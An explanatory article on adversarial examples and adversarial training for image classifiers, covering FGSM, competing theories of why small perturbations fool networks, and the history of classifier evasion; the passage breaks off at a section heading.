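# Adversarial networks and adversarial training: robustness to outliers and use against deployed models

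## Background: outliers, neural networks and two meanings of "adversarial"

Adversarial methods in machine learning set one optimisation procedure against another. One family of methods searches for the change to an input that most worsens a model's performance, then trains the model to correct the errors found. In another, two neural networks train against each other, one producing artificial data and the other learning to tell it from real data. Ian Goodfellow, a computer scientist, worked on both in 2014 and is still associated with both. Attackers make deployed models fail using much the same calculations that engineers use to make models more reliable.

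Whether adversarial networks and adversarial training protect a model against outliers depends on the meaning of "outlier". In the strict sense, an outlier is a data point that does not come from the distribution the model should learn, and it is usually in the training data. People also use the word for a strange input that the model receives after training, and for an input that someone altered on purpose.

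### A classifier and its two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. The standard teaching example is recognizing handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A neural network turns these numbers into ten probabilities, one for each digit, that add up to 1. It does this through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, which depend on adjustable numbers called parameters.

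The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the image shows a 3 and the network gives "3" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the probability is only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

To reduce the loss, one needs to know which way to move. The gradient supplies this: it is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that could change, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that quantity rises. Training takes the gradient with respect to the parameters θ and steps downhill, over and over, with a small step size η:

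θ ← θ − η · ∂loss/∂θ

But the loss depends on the input x as well. Hold the parameters fixed, ask how the loss responds as each pixel grows brighter, and the answer is a second gradient with 784 slopes. If the slope at some pixel is 2, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02. An attacker steps uphill:

x ← x + s · ∂loss/∂x

where s is again a small step. Lecture notes from MIT describe an attack in just these terms: it treats the parameters as fixed and optimises over the input instead. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient for training, delivers the input gradient too, at little extra cost. So the machinery for training a network is already most of the machinery for attacking it.

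### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

An attacker who could change the image without limit could draw a different digit. Researchers therefore limit the size of the change to a perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), and measure that size with a rule called a norm. The usual choice is the max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. With a budget of 0.05, a pixel at 0.40 may end up anywhere between 0.35 and 0.45, and all 784 pixels may change at once.

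The choice of norm can change which of two changes to an image counts as larger. In a 784-pixel image, shifting every pixel by 0.05 has size 0.05 under the max norm, while flipping a single pixel from white to black has size 1. If we instead add up the absolute changes over all pixels, the shift has size 39.2 and the flip still has size 1.

The max norm makes it easier to be sure that an altered image still deserves its old label without paying a person to check. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared several norms on MNIST, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. By Euclidean distance, the closest two images of different digits were a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart, while random noise of at most 0.3 per pixel moved a 4 by 4.8. A Euclidean limit large enough to allow the noise would therefore also allow a change of digit. Under the max norm, the noise measured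 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart, so the noise was smaller than the difference between digits. The max norm also stops an attacker from concentrating the change on a few pixels to erase a stroke. It suits images, but Goodfellow noted that malware would need a quite different rule, such as allowing only changes to the code that preserve its function.

Budgets vary by dataset. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used 0.25 for digits, reasoning that each pixel there means little more than "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the result. In their best-known demonstration, on a photograph, they used 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

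Four more terms recur in this literature. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, though Goodfellow warned that authors use the term for different amounts of access. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated budget, and it is usually an upper bound because a stronger attack may lower it.

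### Three unusual points and one digit classifier

Suppose an annotator labels a clear 1 as a 7, and the image goes into the training set. This image is an outlier in the strict sense. *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the word this way, for erroneous samples that come from mistakes in collecting or labelling data. The harm happens during training. A sensible classifier has a high loss on the mislabelled image, so the parameter gradient pushes the network towards classifying similar strokes as a 7, which later causes errors on ordinary 1s. One bad label among 60,000 hardly matters, but contamination, where points from another source replace a substantial fraction of the data, can matter a great deal. Somebody may also plant bad points deliberately, which security researchers call poisoning. These points also act through training.

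Now suppose the classifier has been trained on clean data, and a user who means no harm gives it a photograph of a shoe. The photograph is an out-of-distribution input, which is an input received after training that is unlike the training data. It doesn't change the network's parameters, but none of the network's ten outputs means "not a digit". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a digit classifier that got only 1.69% of genuine test digits wrong. The average probability on its top choice was still 87% for small greyscale photographs, 92% for typeface characters and 91% for random noise. Hu and colleagues distinguish such inputs from outliers because an out-of-distribution problem requires a mismatch between the training data and the data received in use, while a wrong label in the training set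 does not.

The deliberately altered digit starts as a well-written 3. An attacker computes the input gradient, shifts the pixels within the budget and submits the result, which a person still reads as a 3 but the classifier labels as an 8. This is an adversarial example, an input chosen to make a model err. It also does its harm when the model is in use, without changing the parameters. It is worse than the shoe in one respect, because an attacker who has found a single image that works can reuse it every time, as Goodfellow noted.

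These last two cases differ in intent rather than appearance. Goodfellow once photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model returned only the tag "material". He counted the picture as an adversarial example because he had deliberately looked for a context that would mislead the model. If a shopper had uploaded the same photograph in good faith, it would have been an out-of-distribution input. "Adversarial example" originally meant a clean image with a tiny change made to mislead a model, and many authors still use the term that way.

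These distinctions matter because deleting the mislabelled 1 does not help a classifier handle the shoe, and a classifier that withstands small pixel changes may still label the shoe a 4 with high confidence.

### Evasion before 2014

Researchers studied deliberately altered inputs well before deep networks became good at recognising images. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. These filters were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added the weights up. A spammer could get past them with a few changes that kept the message readable, by misspelling the words that counted most heavily as spam and adding words typical of legitimate mail.

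For a while, nonlinear classifiers seemed safer than linear ones. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked for only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against one nonlinear detector. Biggio and Roli argue that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this detector, so its failure was weak evidence of how a better attack would perform.

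*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes a better attack, which follows the gradient of the detector's output. The targets were detectors that counted about 100 kinds of keyword in a PDF file. Removing a keyword risks corrupting the file, so the attack could only add them. Five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past a linear detector. Small neural networks were harder to evade, because their output was nearly flat in many places and the gradient there gave no direction. The attack could make progress again when it also moved each file towards known legitimate ones. The attacker did not need the detector's parameters. In the tests without that extra step, using a substitute model trained on 100 files, labelled by querying the target, worked almost as well. The paper also shows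 a handwritten 3 altered until a classifier labels it a 7.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) came across the same phenomenon in December of that year, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, while trying to understand what deep networks learn. According to Biggio and Roli, they searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer and expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible. After such changes, a network labelled a set of quite different photographs "ostrich". On images of digits, random noise heavy enough to make them hardly readable still left about half the answers correct, while far smaller computed changes left none correct. Many of the altered images also misled networks that had a different design or were trained on separate data. This is called transfer, and black-box attackers can exploit it.

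Goodfellow, a co-author, says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. Szegedy and colleagues also trained on such examples, mixing a constantly refreshed pool of them into the training data of a small digit-recognition network. Its error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with a standard penalty on large weights. Finding each example was slow, which made larger experiments difficult.

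Biggio and Roli object, with reason, to histories that begin in 2014. Biggio's group published first, but Goodfellow calls the two gradient-based discoveries concurrent, since the earliest record he has of Szegedy's work is an e-mail from 2012. It seems fair to credit Biggio's group with the first published gradient attacks on nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks, and Szegedy's group with discovering that large image networks fail in the same way under changes people cannot see.

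### The two inventions of 2014

*Generative Adversarial Nets*, by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN) in June 2014. A GAN consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers into, for example, an image of a digit. The discriminator takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the real data. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to better tell real images from generated ones and updating the generator so that the discriminator rates its images as more likely to be real. The paper compares the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who both improve until nobody can tell counterfeit notes from genuine ones. In the ideal case, the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the discriminator returns one half for every input.

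Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains why this is more naturally a game than an ordinary optimisation problem. Each network's loss depends on both networks' parameters, but each network can adjust only its own. The solution is therefore an equilibrium, where neither network can improve alone, rather than the minimum of a single fixed loss.

The December invention uses only one network. Goodfellow, by then at Google, and his co-authors Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy replaced the previous year's slow search with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by epsilon in whichever direction raises the loss. FGSM needs only one gradient calculation, which made adversarial training practical. At each step, Goodfellow and colleagues generated new adversarial examples against the current classifier and trained it on those together with the clean images. The classifier's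 opponent is a formula with no parameters of its own, so it does not learn from one round to the next.

The two are easy to confuse because they share an author, a year and the word "adversarial". The December paper also notes that adversarial training can be interpreted as learning to play an adversarial game. The two share some mathematics as well. Real images never enter the generator's updates directly. The generator learns only from gradients that pass back through the discriminator to its input, and an attacker uses the same kind of input gradient. The conference version of the GAN paper already notes that people sometimes confuse GANs with adversarial examples. It also notes a possible problem for GANs. If small changes can make a network confident for no reason a person could see, a generator might raise its score without producing anything that looks like a digit.

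The complaint had little effect. Goodfellow (2016) presented *Introduction to Generative Adversarial Networks* at a workshop titled "Adversarial Training", and people still often say "adversarial network" for either invention. Training a GAN produces a generator of new digits, whereas adversarial training, the December method, is meant to produce a classifier that still recognizes a 3 after an attacker has altered the image.

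## What an adversarial example is and why it works

Two definitions of "adversarial example" are in common use, and Goodfellow helped to write both. The narrow one dates from a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues defined adversarial examples more exactly as dataset examples with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that cause the model to give a confident wrong answer. The broad definition appeared in *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), an OpenAI blog post by Goodfellow and five co-authors. It covers any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", even if the change is large or the input isn't based on a clean original.

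Goodfellow has since added that an adversarial example need not fool the model. If only successes counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare two models. He also defines a mistake as a departure from the correct answer, not from what people perceive, because people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions too. Usage still varies on both points. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) count only inputs that change the model's answer and that a person would still classify correctly.

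### Hard cases for the definitions

OpenAI has warned that an attacker could put stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a yield sign. The broad definition covers this sign no matter how conspicuous the stickers are. The narrow one covers it only if the change is small, which depends on the norm used to measure it. Stickers that turn patches of red to white affect few pixels but change each one greatly, so they exceed any ordinary max-norm limit. Excluding the sign for that reason makes no sense for road safety, because the car will still fail to stop and a driver who notices the stickers will probably take them for graffiti.

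If noise in a camera sensor happens to cause a mistake on one photograph in ten thousand, neither definition applies, because nobody chose the noise. But if an attacker generates random noise ten thousand times and submits the one version that works, the broad definition applies because, as with the apple in the mesh bag, somebody looked for the mistake. It is doubtful that this noise counts as "worst-case", because the search was so inefficient that a far more damaging change almost certainly exists within the same budget.

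Definitions differ on whether an image that people also misread can be an adversarial example. Suppose an attacker photographs a coiled rope in poor light, and both the model and most people mistake it for a snake. On Goodfellow's reading, the photograph is an adversarial example, and a good enough model would do better on it than people do. Stevinson and colleagues would exclude it. The narrow definition also excludes it, because the attacker had no clean photograph to alter.

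A digit's true class is harder to define than a rope's, because whether a mark is a 3 depends on little more than what the writer meant and what readers see. If a change within the budget makes people read a 3 as an 8, the usual benchmark still counts "8" as an error, because it copies the label from the clean image. Goodfellow proposes using the largest budget that never changes the true class.

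The broad definition seems better for security, where visible attacks matter too. But it depends on the attacker's intent, which nobody can put into a calculation. The narrow definition gives a mathematical problem, which is to find the change within epsilon that raises the loss most, and most theories of why adversarial examples exist start from it.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that nearly invisible changes to an input can fool deep networks because the networks are too linear. When Szegedy and colleagues reported such changes in 2013, the usual guess was that the networks were extremely nonlinear and perhaps overfitted to their training data.

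Their argument begins with precision. An 8-bit image discards all detail below 1/255 of the range from black to white, so a sensible classifier should not care about changes smaller than that. A linear classifier with enough inputs has to care. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If an attacker adds a change δ to the input, the score moves by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. The budget allows each δᵢ to lie anywhere between −ε and +ε. The terms do not affect one another, so the attacker can maximise each separately, by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative:

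δ = ε · sign(w)

shift in score = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

Here m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. (The paper gives the change as sign(w), without the epsilon, but its formula for the shift includes it.) An attacker who wants to lower the score reverses every sign.

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 features and weights that are all 0.1 in size, some positive and some negative. It gives an input a score of 2, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts to a probability of 0.88. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 per feature can change the score by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 through any one feature. But if the attacker changes all 1,000 features in the directions that lower the score, it falls by 5, to −3, and the probability drops to 0.05.

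Random changes of the same size barely move the score. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change, most of the changes cancel out, and the total shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16. Lowering the score from 2 to 0 would take a random shift of more than twelve standard deviations. The aligned shift grows in proportion to n, while the typical random shift grows only in proportion to √n. With ten features, the attacker could have moved the score by only 0.05, and our intuitions about small changes come from spaces with even fewer dimensions.

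Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier of this kind, a logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. The worst-case change at a budget of 0.25 raised the error to 99%, yet a human observer would not recognise that change as having anything to do with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

The shift grows with n only if the weights stay the same size as features are added. Doubling the resolution of a photograph replaces each pixel with four that carry nearly the same information. If a classifier gives each of the four a quarter of the old weight, the worst-case shift does not change. So extra pixels do not by themselves make a model fragile. Fragility depends on how large ε times the sum of the absolute weights is compared with the scores that ordinary inputs receive.

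### From the linear case to FGSM

No single list of weights describes a deep network. Near a particular input x, though, one can replace the loss with its tangent:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + δ · g, where g = ∂loss/∂x

The attacker cannot affect loss(x), so what remains is to make δ · g as large as possible within the budget. That is the linear problem again, with the input gradient g in the place of w, and it has the same solution:

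δ = ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. The only approximation is the tangent, because the second step, choosing the perturbation that raises the tangent most, is exact. For logistic regression, the approximation doesn't change which perturbation is chosen, because the loss always rises as the score for the correct class falls, so FGSM finds the true worst case.

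Using only the sign of the gradient helps when a network is confident and correct. Its loss is then close to zero and its gradient is tiny, so a step proportional to the gradient would barely change the image. A step based on the sign changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, except where rounding has made the gradient exactly zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the tangent approximates a deep network well because engineers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. Older networks used an S-shaped function, and engineers tuned them to stay on its nearly straight middle part. If the linear explanation is right, this near-linearity also makes networks easy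 to attack.

A deep network does not have to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. With a large enough hidden layer, it can approximate any reasonable function, including one that stays constant around each training point but gives different answers at different points. A purely linear model cannot do this. Ordinary training does not require the network to stay constant around each point, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a reason to train on adversarial examples.

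### What the 2014 experiments found

The attack results from 2014 are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small and had no defences. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, FGSM made a softmax classifier (a linear model with one score for each digit) misclassify 99.9% of the test images, at an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, at an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at a budget of 0.1 and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The CIFAR-10 pixel values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the attack changed each pixel by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

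The linear model did worst of all, which counts against the view that depth causes adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues also took the success of FGSM, an attack that needs little computation, as evidence for their linear explanation. It is some evidence, because one long step in a fixed direction should often have missed if the loss curved sharply within the perturbation budget. But we would expect much the same result under any theory in which the gradient points towards adversarial examples, so FGSM's success does little to distinguish the linear explanation from later ones.

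The field's best-known picture comes from the same paper. It shows a photograph of a panda that, after being altered by FGSM, the image classifier GoogLeNet labels a gibbon with high confidence. Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change applies to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image used for publication, so the two printed pandas are identical. An attacker who could submit only ordinary 8-bit image files would have needed a slightly larger change.

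Two other explanations did badly in the same experiments. One is that classifiers are easy to fool because they learn only to separate the categories, not what real data look like. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a generative model, a type of Boltzmann machine that learns the structure of the images and uses it to classify them. It misclassified only 0.88% of clean digits, but 97.5% under FGSM at a budget of 0.25. They acknowledged that some other form of generative training might still help.

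Averaging over many networks should cancel out weaknesses peculiar to each one. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random starting points, still got 91.1% wrong when the attack targeted all twelve and 87.9% wrong when it targeted only one. The twelve therefore have the weakness in common. They had the same design and training set, though, so a more varied ensemble might have fared differently.

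In another experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues took a single image of a 4, moved it steadily forwards and backwards along the FGSM direction, and recorded the network's score for each digit. The scores changed in visibly straight segments. The network gave the correct answer only in a narrow band around the original image, and gave wrong answers over long unbroken stretches beyond it. This result counts against an older idea that adversarial examples are scattered through the space of images like the rational numbers among the reals, present everywhere but only at exact points.

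The linear explanation predicts this. If the loss is roughly linear, any large enough change that points broadly the same way as the gradient will cause an error, and a change computed for one image will often cause an error on another. Linearity would also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same data all come to resemble the same linear classifier. When a softmax classifier and a maxout network both erred, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

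### Is the path to an adversarial example straight?

A ReLU network is exactly linear inside small regions of the input space and bends where one region meets the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds every bend along a straight line between two inputs. The algorithm follows the line through the network one layer at a time and marks each point where the input to some unit crosses zero, so the network is exactly linear between neighbouring marks.

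Researchers traced the straight line from a test image to its FGSM counterpart and found that it crossed many of the network's linear regions. If the linear explanation were literally true, both images would lie in the same region. The line also tended to cross more regions than a line of equal length in a random direction. In one comparison of ordinary networks, the median ratio was 1.36, although about a quarter of the lines had a ratio below 1. So the network is, if anything, less linear in the direction FGSM chooses than in a random one.

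Sotoudeh and Thakur granted that this test is stricter than the theory requires. A function can have many slight bends and still be nearly linear, and the tangent is a good enough approximation if the gradient stays roughly constant. So they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the rest of the path, and found an average error of more than 250%. They concluded that the tangent is a poor approximation in these regions and that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

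The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's components. If the gradient kept its direction along the path but grew to three and a half times its original length, the relative error would be 250%, and the attack would work exactly as well. Such growth is expected, because the gradient of the loss is small where the network is confident and correct, and larger where its confidence falls. The average error does not distinguish changes in length from changes in direction.

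Another finding by Sotoudeh and Thakur seems more damaging to the linear explanation. If excessive linearity causes the problem, networks that resist attack should be less linear than ordinary ones, but networks trained for robustness turned out to be more linear, with up to five times fewer bends. A defender of the linear explanation can reasonably reply that these networks have smaller slopes for an attacker to add up. But that reply attributes the problem to the size of the slopes rather than to linearity. Many small changes can still add up to a large one, but "too linear" is probably the wrong description of the problem.

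### Features rather than bugs

The arithmetic shows how small changes can add up, but it doesn't explain why training should produce weights that respond to changes people cannot see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). According to Elimadi's summary in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), they argue that models rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the correct label on clean data but do not survive small perturbations. For example, photographs of cats might share a faint texture that people never notice. Training only for accuracy rewards a classifier for using that texture, and an attacker can then add it to a photograph of a dog.

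Striking evidence for this view comes from training on data that look mislabelled. Researchers alter images towards a wrong label, attach that label to them, and train a new model on the result. The new model behaves correctly on clean images, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists among the facts that any theory must explain. A model could hardly learn to recognise ordinary cats from what look like dogs labelled "cat" unless the perturbations contained real information about cats.

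This is consistent with the linear arithmetic. In a linear model the worst-case change is ε · sign(w), and w comes from the training data, so the change must carry some information about the real classes. The linear account can explain how tiny changes add up, and the data account can explain why the model is sensitive to them. The two accounts do lead to different predictions, however. If the fault lies in the data, removing the fragile patterns from the training set should make a model more robust even with the same architecture, and models of different design should share a weakness when they share data. Changing the architecture should help if the cause is linearity.

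### Superposition

According to a newer theory, adversarial examples work because of how networks store concepts. A layer with 20 numbers has at most 20 mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents 100 concepts as directions in that layer, some of them must overlap, so activating one concept slightly activates or suppresses others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition and its side effect interference. Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, because few concepts are present at once and the network can learn thresholds that ignore weak signals.

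An attacker can activate many irrelevant concepts together. Suppose that 100 concepts each overlap with a target concept by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.05. The target then rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, perhaps enough to pass its threshold. This is the same sum as in the linear explanation, with overlaps between concepts instead of weights. It would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since they consist of many fragments that are unrelated except for their overlap with the target.

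Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed a link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in 2022, and Gorton and Lewis tested it in both directions on toy networks. Each network compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. Networks pack in more features when each feature is rarely present, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often features appeared. Attacks did more damage as superposition rose, with a correlation of about 0.99 under one type of attack. However, vulnerability dipped when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. When the researchers then trained the networks on adversarial examples, superposition fell.

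In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction, whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition in a real network. Nobody can measure it directly either, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of learned concepts. The activity of robust versions of ResNet18 was easier to rebuild, which they interpreted as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but robust networks may produce smoother, more regular activity that is easier for any method to compress.

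They also counted how many dictionary entries became active. In the last stage of ResNet18, clean images activated about 126 on average. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the permitted range after each one, raised this to 351. FGSM raised it only to 128, although it had increased the count by nearly 30% in the earliest layers. The clearest sign of interference therefore comes from PGD, the stronger attack, and the evidence for the theory is weaker for FGSM, the method that produced the panda example.

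Stevinson and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in October 2025, make the more modest claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. Their toy task gives the network pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. They can therefore recompute the correct answer after every attack and exclude changes that really turn one class into another. The network must pass everything through a narrow middle layer. Attacks succeeded when that layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, but 1,000 attempts at each attack budget produced no adversarial examples when the two numbers were equal.

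They also derived the best possible attack from the overlaps between classes and compared it with the attack PGD found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, where 1 means the same direction and random directions average 0. A close match is to be expected, because the toy network is linear, so the formula for the best attack is just its gradient, and PGD follows gradients. The more informative result is that the uncompressed network, which was also linear, had no adversarial examples. This shows that linearity alone does not create them. A large shift in the score is a mistake only if the correct answer has not shifted with it, and a linear network that has learned the true rule makes no such mistakes.

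The evidence from image classifiers is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, and tested whether the overlaps between classes predicted the side effects of an attack. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship". With only two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but the network's accuracy on unaltered images was 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. The correlation also rose in networks without a narrow layer when strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) compressed their activity into fewer dimensions. The experiment supports superposition as a cause of adversarial vulnerability in heavily compressed networks, but gives little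 reason to think it is the main cause elsewhere.

The theory also predicts that attacks transfer between models that arrange their concepts in the same way. In the toy networks, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as stronger correlations in the data forced separate models into the same arrangement. The features account also predicts that models trained on the same data share weaknesses, so transfer alone can't distinguish the two accounts. They differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the pattern itself, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with.

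In August 2026, Elimadi tried to combine the two accounts. Using the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, he gave 30 features a strong signal and 70 a weak one, with the weak features representing non-robust ones. Networks trained on adversarial examples dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every setting, including settings where ordinary training dropped none. With fewer features to store, these networks had less superposition.

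The experiment's design nearly guaranteed this result. Strong features had an amplitude of 6 and weak ones 0.2, and the attack budget was a tenth of the average size of the whole input. At the sparsest setting, that budget was roughly 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take. An attacker could therefore erase or fake any weak feature, so keeping one does little to improve the network's performance. The result also raises a problem for the superposition theory. If training on adversarial examples works by discarding fragile features, those features may have caused the vulnerability, and the fall in superposition may be a by-product of removing them. Separating these explanations would require changing superposition in a real network while holding its features fixed, which Gorton and Lewis could not do.

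### Do clean neurons count against superposition?

Several papers from late 2026 argue that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons that mix unrelated concepts were the classic evidence for superposition, so if they are rare, the superposition theory of adversarial examples may lose its foundation.

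A language model can store overlapping concepts elsewhere even if they don't overlap in its neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. Stevinson and colleagues built their narrow layer to imitate a residual stream, and Gorton and Lewis measured at the outputs of ResNet18's residual stages, so both papers concern the place where Linsefors expects overlap.

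In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They infer that neurons matter mostly when they fire strongly, though they allow that some neurons have several unrelated roles. But according to the superposition theory, weak signals are harmless on ordinary inputs and become harmful when an attacker lines up a great many of them. A test on ordinary text cannot detect this effect.

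Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even for the mixed neurons of InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers first described them. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is the network that misclassified the panda as a gibbon, and it has no residual stream that could hold overlapping concepts. If Cammarata is right (he calls his essay a working hypothesis), superposition is much less likely to explain the most famous adversarial example. He has also retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are now easy to interpret. Gorton and Lewis expect robustness and interpretability to go together. Running FGSM against the old and new versions with the same perturbation budget would test this with little compute.

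## Adversarial training against perturbed inputs

Engineers can use adversarial training without knowing which explanation of adversarial examples is correct. It targets inputs that someone alters after the model is deployed, not outliers in the strict sense.

### The 2014 objective

Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to two losses:

training loss = ½ · loss(x) + ½ · loss(x + ε · sign(g))

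Here g is the input gradient, so the second term is the loss on an FGSM example. The weight of one half was a first guess and was never tuned. The altered images keep their original labels. They are regenerated at each training step because the most damaging direction changes with the parameters.

The update treats the perturbation as fixed. The derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it is defined, so gradient descent gets no information about how the attack will change with the parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried smoother perturbations that provide this information, but these improved the network less.

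For logistic regression, we can write down the worst-case loss exactly. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let softplus(z) stand for log(1 + e^z). The ordinary loss is softplus(−y(w·x + b)), which is small when the score w·x + b has the same sign as y and is far from zero. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the expression inside the softplus becomes

−y(w·x + b) − y(w·δ)

The attacker controls only the last term. Within the budget its largest value is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε‖w‖₁, and the attacker reaches it with δ = −εy · sign(w). Softplus always rises with its input, so the worst-case loss is

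softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

Goodfellow and colleagues printed this as softplus(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is correct only for y = 1. For y = −1, the printed form subtracts ε‖w‖₁ instead of adding it, so it would reward large weights.

The formula resembles an L1 penalty, the standard method of adding λ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small, but here ε‖w‖₁ is inside the softplus. For the earlier classifier, with 1,000 weights of size 0.1 and a budget of 0.05, ε‖w‖₁ is 5. If an image has a score of 2 in favour of the correct class, the expression inside the softplus is 3, and a small increase in ε‖w‖₁ raises the loss by 0.95 times that increase. If the score is 12, the expression is −7 and the factor falls to about 0.001. Adversarial training therefore almost stops shrinking the weights once the model is right by more than an attacker can undo, whereas an L1 penalty has the same effect whatever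 the score. If a model is too simple to achieve such scores, adversarial training keeps shrinking its weights and makes a poor fit worse.

An L1 penalty also overestimates the damage an attacker can do when there are several classes, because it is calculated as if the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for each class's score. In fact, the same perturbation affects every score. In a maxout network for digits, an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer kept training error above 5%. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.25 worked well on the same kind of network.

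### Results on digits

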